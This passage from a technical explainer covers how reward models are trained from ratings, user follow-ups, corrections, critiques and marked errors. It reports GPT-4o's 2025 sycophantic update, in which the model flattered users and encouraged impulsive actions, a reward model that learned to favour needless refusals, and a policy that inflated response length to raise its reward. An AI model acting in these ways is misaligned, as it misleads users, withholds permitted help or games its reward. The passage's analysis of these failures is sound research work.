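Suppose the cut points are −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. B has a true reward of 1, so the probability that an annotator gives it a 3 is 24%. The probability is 20% each for a 2 and a 4, and 18% each for a 1 and a 5. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual score, which is 1.41 for a 3 and 1.70 for a 1.

An alternative, the all-threshold loss, computes a logistic loss at each of the four cut points, based on whether the response should be above or below it, and adds them up. For B, the total is 1.35 if the annotator gave a 3 and 3.35 if the annotator gave a 1, so this loss penalizes distant errors more heavily.

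If annotators give a 5 to everything decent, the highest cut point moves down, but the model still can't learn from two 5s which response is better. Adding a constant to all the rewards and cut points doesn't change the predicted ratings. The constant must be the same for every prompt, so rewards remain comparable across prompts.

A thumbs rating has one cut point. If developers fix it at zero, the loss is −log σ(r) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(−r) for a thumbs-down.

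To use HelpSteer2 for direct preference optimization, Wang and colleagues took the response with the higher helpfulness score as the preferred one. They discarded pairs with equal scores, which left 7,221 of about 10,000 training pairs.

Converting scores to preferences cancels out leniency if the same annotator scored both responses. An annotator who scores three responses 5, 4 and 3 and another who scores them 3, 2 and 1 produce the same three preferences. But in early experiments for HelpSteer2-Preference, Bradley-Terry models trained on converted scores did relatively poorly. Wang and colleagues suspect that annotators who score responses one at a time pay less attention to small differences between them.

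### Learning from the order of ratings

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proposes R4, a method that trains simulated robots using recorded behavior rated in classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Its loss uses only the order of the classes.

At each training step, R4 samples one recording from every rating class, predicts the total reward of each and ranks the predictions. The loss is the average squared difference between predicted rank and rating class. R4 uses a smooth approximation of rank because ordinary ranks change in sudden jumps and so provide no useful gradient for training.

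In the Eiffel Tower example, answer A is in class 2, B in class 1 and C in class 0. If the network wrongly puts C above B, A gets rank 2, B rank 0 and C rank 1, so the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If the network gets the order right, the loss is zero whether the predicted rewards are 2, 1 and 0 or 50, 1 and 0.

An older method for learning from ratings fixes the boundaries between classes in advance and pulls every recording's predicted reward toward the middle of its class. R4 needs no boundaries and doesn't penalize differences within a class. Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward function minimizes R4's loss if and only if it puts every higher-rated recording above every lower-rated one. The proof assumes exact ranks and error-free ratings, so it doesn't cover real ratings, which contain errors.

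In tests with simulated ratings, R4 learned significantly faster than all four competing methods on three of six robot tasks and reached higher final performance on four. Three of the competitors learned from comparisons. Every method received the same number of labels, but a person has to watch two recordings to make a comparison and only one to give a rating, so the test if anything favored the comparison-based methods.

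In another study, eight people each rated recordings from one or two tasks, giving 100 ratings per task. They could choose how many classes to use and used between 4 and 12, with some putting only a single recording in a class. R4 still did better than the older rating method on both tasks. Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they did not find the rating hard.

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each participant, which avoided pooling ratings from people with different standards. The study included no comparison-based method. Extending R4 to chatbots would raise another difficulty, because a prompt with two or three responses rarely has one in every rating class. Developers would have to rank responses to different prompts together, and the order would be right only if a "good" poem and a "good" answer about the Eiffel Tower were equally good.

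### Ratings from ordinary conversations

Users often reveal what they think of a response in their next message. Someone who receives answer B might write "Isn't it 330 meters?" or just "Thanks". *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) turns such messages into training data for a reward model of the same name.

They started with WildChat, the same collection of chatbot conversations that supplied some of NVIDIA's prompts. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and only 1% as positive. For the full dataset, it sorted the messages into five levels:

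1. explicit rejection
2. correction of an error
3. neutral or ambiguous
4. positive engagement, such as an enthusiastic follow-up question
5. explicit satisfaction

Peng and colleagues then relabeled about 12,300 neutral messages as positive because the user had expressed approval within two turns of them on a similar topic. They also corrected 572 cases in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. Dropping the remaining neutral messages left 186,000 labeled responses.

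These labels are a language model's interpretations of user feedback. When the user's message is unclear, the classifier's instructions allow it to judge the response itself, recording a good response as positive engagement and a poor one as rejection. Some labels may therefore reflect the classifier's judgment of the response more than the user's.

WildReward uses an ordinal loss. The four remaining levels become scores from 1 to 4, and the network estimates the probabilities that the score exceeds 1, 2 and 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of those three probabilities, so probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give a reward of 2.5. The table compares the larger, eight-billion-parameter version with eight conventional reward models of up to 70 billion parameters.

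| Benchmark | WildReward | Range of the other models |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 84.8–95.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 69.7% | 42.1–62.8% |
| PPE, human preferences | 62.5% | 59.2–64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 60.6–64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 59.7–70.2% |

WildReward did best where length or style makes the wrong response look attractive, as in the hard pairs of RM-Bench. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. Another possible reason is that WildReward is built on Qwen3, a newer base model than the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models behind most of the other reward models. WildReward scored near the bottom on RewardBench.

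In another experiment, the researchers compared datasets of equal size, one of which had ten times as many users. The dataset with more users consistently produced a better reward model. Product feedback has this advantage over a small team of annotators like the one OpenAI hired for InstructGPT.

The 572 corrected refusals had a large effect for their number. They raised the rate at which the smaller version of WildReward preferred a refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. But they also made the reward model more inclined to favor needless refusals. Its accuracy on harmless prompts, where it should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal, fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

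Peng and colleagues also used WildReward to train a policy, Llama 3.1 8B, through direct preference optimization. During training, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. The policy's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 with a conventional reward model. When the policy generated its responses before training, the average rose only to 58.6, which supports using on-policy data.

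### Thumbs ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

Thumbs ratings come directly from users and need no classifier, but they measure whether a user liked a response, which is not always whether it was good. OpenAI saw this difference in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

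OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

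A small change in weights can cause this. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering response scores 0.4 points lower overall. At 60%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and reinforcement learning will then make the policy more flattering. OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

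OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users gave positive results, and OpenAI decided to launch. That trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It was poorly suited to catching the problem because a model trained to earn more thumbs-ups would be expected to do well on a test that counts them.

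The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It was more cautious about the cause in its later account, where it called its view of the role each change played an "early assessment" and said only that user feedback likely amplified the shift. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from that data.

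## Corrected responses

An annotator who corrects a response records both that something was wrong and what should have been there instead. Given answer B about the Eiffel Tower, the annotator changes 230 m to 330 m and submits "1889, 330 m". The developers then have two versions of the same text, and the difference between them is the feedback. (People can correct robots in a similar way, by pushing an arm onto a better path.)

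Users also make corrections unprompted when they fix a chatbot's draft email or code before using it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that such edits are free and probably of reasonable quality, since users need the result themselves. A single edit provides an example of a good response, a preference for the new version over the old one, and a measure of how much work the old one needed. The example can train the policy by imitation, and the other two can train a reward model.

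### Pairs and edit distances

The simplest conversion treats the correction as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one, then applies the Bradley-Terry loss. Two answers that a model wrote separately usually differ in many ways, so the preference label doesn't identify which difference mattered to the annotator. B and its correction differ by only one digit, so the network can't fit that label by rewarding length or tone.

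The drawback is that small differences are hard to learn. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging. When the responses to a prompt were only a few edits apart, the model gave them meaningfully different scores only if it had the correct answer for reference.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's annotators compared responses from two different models and, for some prompts, then improved the one they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to change. This produced a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. An annotator who saw B and C would choose B and fix the height, which creates A and gives the ranking A, B, C. The reward model learns from responses better than those the models currently write, which is useful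 because the policy is supposed to improve. Meta trained on these rankings with Llama 2's loss but dropped the margin because the margin helped less as the dataset grew.

The other conversion scores the original by how much it was edited. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other.

| Original | Submitted version | Characters changed |
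|---|---|---|
| 1889, 330 m | 1889, 330 m | 0 |
| 1889, 230 m | 1889, 330 m | 1 |
| 1899, 230 m | 1889, 330 m | 2 |
| 1889, 330 m | 1889, 330 meters | 5 |

The first three rows put A, B and C in the right order, but only because each error happens to be one digit. In the last row, a correct answer gets the worst score because the editor prefers whole words. In longer responses, even serious errors may barely affect the score. The responses that annotators edited for NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 averaged 1,643 characters, so one wrong digit would be 0.06% of a response of that length.

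### Why a correction implies a preference

In an ordinary comparison, the annotator judges two existing responses, and the judgment may be little more than a guess. When correcting a response, *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel et al., 2024) notes, the editor first decides that the original is not good enough and then writes a new version to improve on it. The paper therefore describes these preferences as reliable "by construction". It studies translation, where comparisons are difficult because one version may be more fluent and the other more faithful.

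An original that the editor doesn't change provides no pair. In the English-to-Russian data that Berger and colleagues used, editors left 57% of the 9,290 machine translations unchanged, compared with 6% of 7,000 in the English-to-German data. Unchanged texts still count as good examples, and their edit distance of zero is a usable score.

The study trained a translator directly on the pairs, without a reward model, using a relative of direct preference optimization. Because the correction always beats its original, nothing in the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the gap between them back down, a problem that reward models share. The researchers therefore chose a loss that penalizes the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches the target.

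The table gives scores out of 100 on an automatic measure of translation quality. The fourth row shows the result of a first round of training by imitation alone, followed by training that combines imitation and preferences.

| Version | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Translator before training | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| Preference pairs only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Imitation of the corrections | 97.0 | 93.6 |
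| Imitation, then both | 97.6 | 94.8 |
| The human corrections themselves | 97.0 | 93.8 |

Training on pairs alone worked badly in Russian because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. Preference training changes the relative probabilities of two outputs, but both can remain unlikely. A reward model avoids this problem because it only scores text. The study is therefore good evidence that corrections contain usable preferences, but it doesn't show how well a reward model would learn them.

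Misra and colleagues connect corrections to the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that people sometimes edit in the wrong direction. Suppose that the policy writes A and B equally often and that A's true score is 1 higher than B's. Edits from B to A are then 2.7 times as common as edits from A to B, so 27% of the edits between them replace the right height with the wrong one. Real editors would almost never do that, so the score gap fitted to their edits would be much larger than 1. Reward scores learned from corrections may therefore not be on the same scale as scores learned from comparisons.

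### Training on pairs and scores together

*LocQE* (Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026) uses each correction in both ways. It starts with COMETKiwi, a network that scores a translation's quality against its source text, so it is in effect a reward model for translation. COMETKiwi had been trained mainly on news and encyclopedia text. On commercial material such as manuals and interface labels, it scored the human correction above the original machine translation only 53.1% of the time.

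The translation company LILT had no large set of human scores for such material, but it did have many corrections by its translators. From these, the researchers built two losses:

pair loss = max(0, 0.02 − (score of correction − score of original))

score loss = (score of original − target score)²

The pair loss is zero once the correction scores at least 0.02 higher than the original translation, a meaningful difference on COMETKiwi's scale. The target score comes from chrF++, which measures how many short runs of characters and words the original shares with its correction. Correcting a single digit barely lowers this score, so the researchers subtract 20 points out of 100 whenever the translator changed a number, a web address or an item marked as not for translation. They then standardize the scores within each client's project.

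The main model trained on 10,000 scores and 5,000 pairs, mixed at random in every batch. The table compares it with models trained on 15,000 examples of one type.

| Training | Prefers the correction | Correlation with professional scores | Prefers the correct long number |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 0.107 | 85.2% |
| Pairs only | 66.9% | 0.044 | 33.1% |
| Scores only | 51.1% | 0.145 | 96.8% |
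| Pairs and scores | 59.6% | 0.135 | 89.3% |

When trained only on pairs, the model got better at choosing between two translations of the same text, but it did so by compressing all its scores into a band about twice as wide as the 0.02 margin. This left little room to rank translations of different texts. When trained only on scores, the model kept a sensible range, but it was never trained to choose between two translations of the same text and did no better than chance at it. In the mixture, the score loss keeps the scores spread out and the pair loss trains the model to rank the correction higher.

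The mixture is a compromise on these measures and is not the best on any of them. It beat the other models on a test of general translations from outside the company, choosing the better version 67.6% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the model trained on scores alone, 63.9% for the one trained on pairs alone and 66.2% for the original COMETKiwi. These differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run. All three trained models also lost some general ability. On a broad test of translation errors, the original scored 17.9, the mixture 12.0 and the model trained only on pairs 3.7.

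Hämmerl and colleagues credit the 20-point penalty for the gain on long numbers (last column), which pairs alone did not produce. They also added 5,000 artificial pairs in which the rejected version contained one small planted error, such as a wrong digit or a missing space. Accuracy on a test of such errors rose from 64.1% to 89.6%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting real corrections. The translators apparently didn't apply these rules consistently.

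Hämmerl and colleagues also checked how often a correction improves the translation. German-speaking language technologists scored a sample of translations without relying on the edit history. The final human version beat the machine translation 61% of the time, lost 14% of the time and tied otherwise. If each tie counts as half a win, the human version's win rate is 73.5%, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.02. Labeling every correction a certain win therefore overstates the evidence, and a soft label of about 0.73 would be more accurate. The true figure may be higher, since technologists could miss an improvement that a professional translator made for a particular client.

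### Separating comments from edits

An annotator who both finds and fixes a response's faults may fix only the easy ones. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues split the work between two groups. Three to five annotators commented on each response in 2 to 10 sentences, starting with a standard phrase rating its helpfulness. The researchers kept the three comments that agreed most with each other, because outliers tended to be mistaken, and gave them to a second group, who edited the response.

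The researchers sent responses for editing only after excluding those that most commenters called perfectly helpful, which had nothing to fix, and those that most called not helpful, which someone would have had to rewrite from scratch. This rule would exclude answer A and probably C, leaving only B. The edits therefore provide little evidence about the best and worst responses, so a reward model has to learn about those from comparisons or scores.

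Early on, editors often ignored the comments and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, whereas good edits lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suggest that editors shortened responses because deleting text is easier than writing it. Annotators later redid these tasks properly, which left 3,274 responses with both a bad and a good edit.

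NVIDIA turned this mistake into training data for a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. In half of the pairs, the good edit is preferred to the bad one, and in the other half it is preferred to the unchanged original response. NVIDIA included the originals because a separate model, trained to imitate the editors, returned about 30% of responses unchanged. Human edits keep most of the original words, so the model had learned that copying was usually right. After reinforcement learning with the new reward model, it stopped returning responses unchanged. The effect on overall quality was small. The score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, rose from 86.4 to 87.0, which is within the margin of error.

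This reward model judges only whether an edit follows the comments, not the overall quality of the response. To match comments to edits in the imitation data, the researchers had each editor summarize the changes, then used a language model to remove any comment that the summary did not address.

### Needless edits, missed errors and the editors' style

Needless edits harm both the preference pairs and the edit-distance scores derived from corrections. If an editor changes a correct "330 m" to "330 meters", a reward model trained on the pair learns a preference that most people don't have, and the edit distance lowers a good answer's score. Telling editors to make the smallest change that fixes the fault should help, and change summaries make it easier to spot editors who ignore this instruction.

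Errors that an editor leaves uncorrected do less damage to comparison pairs than to other uses of the data. Suppose an editor corrects only the year in answer C and submits "1889, 230 m". The pair still ranks the two versions correctly, because the edited answer is better than the original. But the edit distance is only one character, so C looks as good as B, and a policy trained to imitate the submission learns the wrong height.

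Misra and colleagues tested partial editing by using a language model to simulate users with a hidden list of preferences, such as a professional greeting or a question-and-answer format. Strong users edited a response to satisfy the whole list, while weak users edited for only a few items each time. They trained policies on these edits and measured how much a strong user then had to edit the policies' responses, relative to response length.

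| Training | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

No method was best in every setting. Imitation barely helped with summaries when the edits came from weak users. Preference pairs worked equally well for emails whether the edits came from weak or strong users, but they made summaries worse when the edits came from strong users. The experiment did not include a policy trained on the amount of editing, so it does not show how well edit distance works as a reward.

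A reward model may learn the editors' style, and this is the hardest fault to detect. In every pair, a person has worked on only the preferred version, so any habit the editors share predicts which version is preferred. If they all write out "meters", the model can get many pairs right by rewarding that word, and it may then score "230 meters" above "330 m" even when 330 is correct. Pairs of good and bad edits, like NVIDIA's, reduce this risk because people wrote both versions.

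*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) provides some evidence of how much this matters. The researchers trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited, each scored for quality from 1 to 10 before and after editing. Training on both pairs and scores again worked best, with 74.3% accuracy on a benchmark of writing quality, compared with 73.4% for scores alone and 67.7% for pairs alone. The researchers also ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the benchmark, counting the passage it rated as more human-looking as its choice.

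| Passages compared | Reward model | AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|
| One by a person, one by a model | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| AI paragraphs and their edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Both by people | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Both by chatbots, judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |

The detector does not assess quality, yet its overall accuracy of 65.0% was higher than that of every general-purpose model in the test. The reward model's near-perfect result in the first row may therefore come largely from recognizing AI text. It must also have learned something else, since it did far better than the detector when people had written both passages. But in the last row, which is closest to a reward model's usual work, it did no better than chance.

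A test with nine professional writers was more encouraging. They ranked AI-written drafts and AI-edited versions of them, and agreed with the reward model about 66% of the time, or 72% when two versions differed by more than one point in reward. Because all the texts were AI-generated, the reward model could not have matched their rankings just by recognizing human writing.

### Training on written critiques

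Comments like those in HelpSteer3 can also train a reward model without anyone editing a response. They suit generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before picking the better one. Developers usually reward such a model only for picking the better response, which it can do half the time by guessing.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often reach the right verdict for poor reasons. Among the HelpSteer3 comparisons that each model judged correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro's critique was flawed in 26% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in 34%. Such a model might prefer answer A to B because A is "clearer" and overlook the height.

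The researchers, at Alibaba, therefore added a bonus for sound reasoning. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1, plus the bonus if the critique's main points sufficiently match those of a human critique. A language model judges the match. Most preference data has no human critiques, so a second network learns to predict the bonus where they are missing.

The bonus raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven individual results.) The researchers also used the reward model to train a policy. Language model judges preferred this policy's answers 52% of the time and those of a policy trained without the bonus 39% of the time.

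Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October, keep more of what the human critique contains. A language model turns each critique into a list of key points. For A and B, the list might be that A's height is right, that B's is 100 meters too low and that both have the right year. A checker then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's own critique, and the bonus is proportional to

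2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

A critique that identifies B's error, omits the year and wrongly calls A's height false would score 2 / (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.4. The marks also help when every attempt at a comparison produces the wrong verdict. The reward model then revises one attempt using the marks, but is not told which response is better.

The training data had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 without. A separate network trained on the human critiques wrote the key points for those without. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

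| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Rewarding right verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Adding Alibaba's bonus | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Alibaba's bonus made almost no difference here, so its benefit seems to depend on the model and the data. Imitating the critiques helped one model and hurt the other. NVIDIA also got a disappointing result in HelpSteer2-Preference, where a model that wrote out its reasons was less accurate than one that only named the better response. Human critiques seem more valuable for checking a reward model's reasoning than as text for it to imitate.

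EnGRICH also improved the policies trained with it. A small Qwen model's score on a newer version of Arena Hard rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with a reward model trained only on verdicts, and to 21.4 with EnGRICH. When Li and colleagues varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, accuracy rose with each increase, and even 3,000 critiques among 60,000 comparisons helped. A developer could therefore pay for written critiques on a small share of the comparisons and collect only preferences for the rest.

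## Marked errors in sentences and steps

An annotator can also highlight the wrong words, sentence or reasoning step without writing a replacement. In answer B about the Eiffel Tower, the annotator marks only "230".

A single score for B shows that something is wrong but not where. If B gets a 3 out of 5, the fault could be the year, the height or the terse style, and the network has to learn which from many other scored responses. The mark shows which directly. It also suggests that "1889" is fine, because the annotator read it and left it unmarked. Similarly, if a ten-step solution is only labeled "wrong", the first error could be in any of the ten steps, so marking it narrows ten possibilities to one.

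### Correcting against marking

Correcting a sentence also shows where its errors are, but it takes longer than marking them. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) measured the difference in *Correct Me If You Can*, using machine translations of TED talks into German. Ten native German speakers, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, each marked the errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more.

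| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences collected for training | 1,042 | 1,035 |
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Sentences left untouched | 273 | 3 |
| Alpha between annotators | 0.201 | 0.542 |
| Alpha between an annotator's first and repeat judgments | 0.522 | 0.820 |
| BLEU after training (23.9 before) | 24.6 | 24.6 |

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking one. (The paper's conclusion puts the saving in effort at "several orders of magnitude", which its own measurements don't support.)

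The translations in the two modes were of similar quality, but annotators left only three sentences unchanged, so they must have rewritten many that were acceptable. They changed more than twice as many words as they marked. In one sentence about a thick forest, an editor fixed a badly chosen adjective but also replaced the German for "it was" with a longer phrase that means the same.

Marks have the opposite weakness, because an annotator can't highlight a word that isn't there. One translation left out "ordinarily", and the German sentence contained nothing to mark for the omission. Similarly, a response of just "1889" to the Eiffel Tower prompt leaves out half the answer but contains no error to highlight. Marks also can't show that words are in the wrong order. Several annotators asked for a way to mark gaps and misplaced words.

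The low agreement on marks is harder to interpret. The researchers computed alpha from the share of words that each annotator marked or changed in a sentence, so it measures agreement on how bad the sentence was, not on which words were wrong. Some of the disagreement may arise because some annotators highlight a whole phrase where others highlight one word.

Kreutzer and colleagues did not train a reward model. They trained the translation model directly, maximizing

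sum over words of weight × log(probability of the word)

with a weight of 0.5 for unmarked words and −0.5 for marked ones. For answer B, this would make "1889" more likely and "230" less likely, without showing the model that 330 is the right number. The gain of 0.7 BLEU points matched the gain from corrections. Training on one-fifth of the corrections, which took about as much effort as all the marks, raised BLEU by only 0.2. In a small test, human raters judged the new translations at least as good as the old ones 64% of the time after training on marks and 65% after training on corrections.

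Random marks also raised BLEU by only 0.2 points, so the annotators' marks were informative. But exactly which words they marked mattered little. BLEU was 24.5 when the researchers gave every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of marked words. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing how bad each sentence was.

### A reward for every segment

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used marked errors to train reward models. Their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, uses a separate reward model for each type of error. They tested it on a small language model that answered questions from supplied passages.

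| Error type | Unit that the reward model judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 69.6% |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole response | 70.9% (on pairs) |

The researchers chose these units after two annotators marked the same 300 responses. The annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. A sentence therefore counts as wrong if any mark overlaps it.

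Suppose B reads "Construction ended in 1889. The tower is 230 m tall." The mark on "230" labels the second sentence as wrong and leaves the first labeled as right. The network takes the whole response as input and estimates the probability of an error in each sentence. The loss is the sum, over the sentences, of the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the network estimates a 10% chance of an error in the first sentence and 60% in the second, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 = 0.616.

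To record missing information, annotators instead marked the sentences in the source passages that the response should have used. The researchers turned these marks into pairs in which the preferred response left out less, and trained a reward model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. This method works only when there is a source text to mark.

During reinforcement learning, the policy earns a reward at the end of each segment, +1 if the reward model finds no error and −1 if it does. The researchers weighted relevance by 0.3, facts by 0.5 and completeness by 0.3. If all three Eiffel Tower answers have two relevant sentences, then leaving completeness aside, their total rewards are:

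- A: 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.6
- B: 2 × 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6
- C: 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.4

The gaps of 1 match the gaps between the true scores. B's penalty comes right after the sentence with the wrong height, and this timing matters more for training than the matching gaps.

Because the rewards are added up, every extra sentence that is true and relevant adds another 0.8 points, so the policy can increase its total reward by writing more. The relevance model is meant to limit this. When the researchers removed it, the average response grew from 102 words to 179, with much of the text copied from the passages. Raising the relevance model's weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut responses from 99 words to 75, but the share of sentences that the factual model passed fell from 82% to 76%.

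The same annotators also compared four responses to each question, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on these preferences. Marking errors and comparing responses each took about six minutes per question. The ordinary model picked the preferred response in only 57.2% of pairs, which suggests that overall quality is harder to judge than a specific fault.

The difference between the resulting policies was smaller. On 200 test questions, annotators preferred Fine-Grained RLHF's response 61 times and ordinary RLHF's 49 times, with 90 ties. Chance could easily produce that gap. The evidence is stronger on completeness, where Fine-Grained RLHF won 39 times and lost 19.

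Another experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of rewarding each segment. They trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. Average toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 when the detector scored only the finished text, and to 0.081 when it scored the change in toxicity after every sentence. Both runs used the same detector, so the larger drop must come from the timing of the rewards. The drawback is that the reward model has to run several times per response.

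More recent work turns marks into preference pairs. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in two long responses, tick reasons, and then choose the better response. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than just choosing the better one, probably because annotators spend most of the time reading. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per response and 0.5 liked ones.

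A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each new version became the preferred response in a pair with the version before it. In human evaluations, the policy trained on these pairs had an Elo rating of 1,634, compared with 1,465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons, a gap that corresponds to a win rate of about 73%. Both policies were trained directly, without a reward model.

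The annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47), but their agreement on exactly which passages to mark was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that annotators may have skipped faults they would have acknowledged if someone had pointed them out. If so, unmarked passages may still contain faults, and that would be a problem for reward models like those in Fine-Grained RLHF, which learn to treat every unmarked sentence as free of errors.

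### Labels on the steps of a solution

Mathematical solutions divide naturally into steps, and a process reward model scores each one. An outcome reward model is trained only on whether the whole solution is right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpenAI's PRM800K, the best-known dataset of human step labels. PRM800K has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4.

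Annotators labeled a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them toward one method. To join the project, they had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, and more test questions appeared among their regular work.

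For most of the project, annotators stopped at the first step they marked negative. Later steps are hard to judge because they can follow correctly from a wrong number. Stopping early also saves time.

The researchers mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. Labeling these solutions is especially informative because the reward model must be mistaken about at least one step in each. The researchers retrained the reward model after each of ten rounds. In these rounds, 87% of the solutions ended in a wrong answer, but 74% of the labeled steps were correct.

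The reward model predicts the label after each step, and its loss is again the negative log probability of the annotator's label. Suppose the prompt asks for the height of a 1:300 model of the Eiffel Tower, and a solution has three steps:

1. The model has 1/300 of the tower's height.
2. The tower is 330 m tall, so the model's height is 330/300 m.
3. 330/300 = 1.3, so the model is 1.3 m tall.

The third step is wrong, since the answer is 1.1 m. If the network assigns the steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30 of being right, the loss is −log 0.98 − log 0.95 − log 0.70 = 0.428. Most of the loss comes from the third step, which should have received a lower probability.

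To compare solutions, the researchers need one score for each. They use the probability that every step is right, which is the product

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.279

A solution that got the division right and had a probability of 0.97 for its last step would score 0.903 and win. Multiplying the step probabilities slightly favors short solutions. A solution with 63 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, would score 0.280. Using the lowest step score instead avoids this, but it made little difference when the reward model chose among 1,860 solutions per problem. Its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

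Using the process reward model to choose among 100 solutions per question gave correct answers to 72.9% of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. Using an outcome reward model gave 63.8%, and taking the most common answer gave 61.3%. The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison in which the large process reward model labeled data for smaller models. Step labels beat whole-solution labels there at every dataset size, and choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Both of these results rely on labels from a model simulating human annotators.

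An earlier paper, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), found less benefit from step feedback. Checking only the final answer was an efficient way to get right answers to grade-school problems, but step feedback helped when the reasoning had to be right too. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the studies mainly to the amount of data, since step labels give better results than final-answer checks only when there are many of them.

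### Human labels against automatic ones

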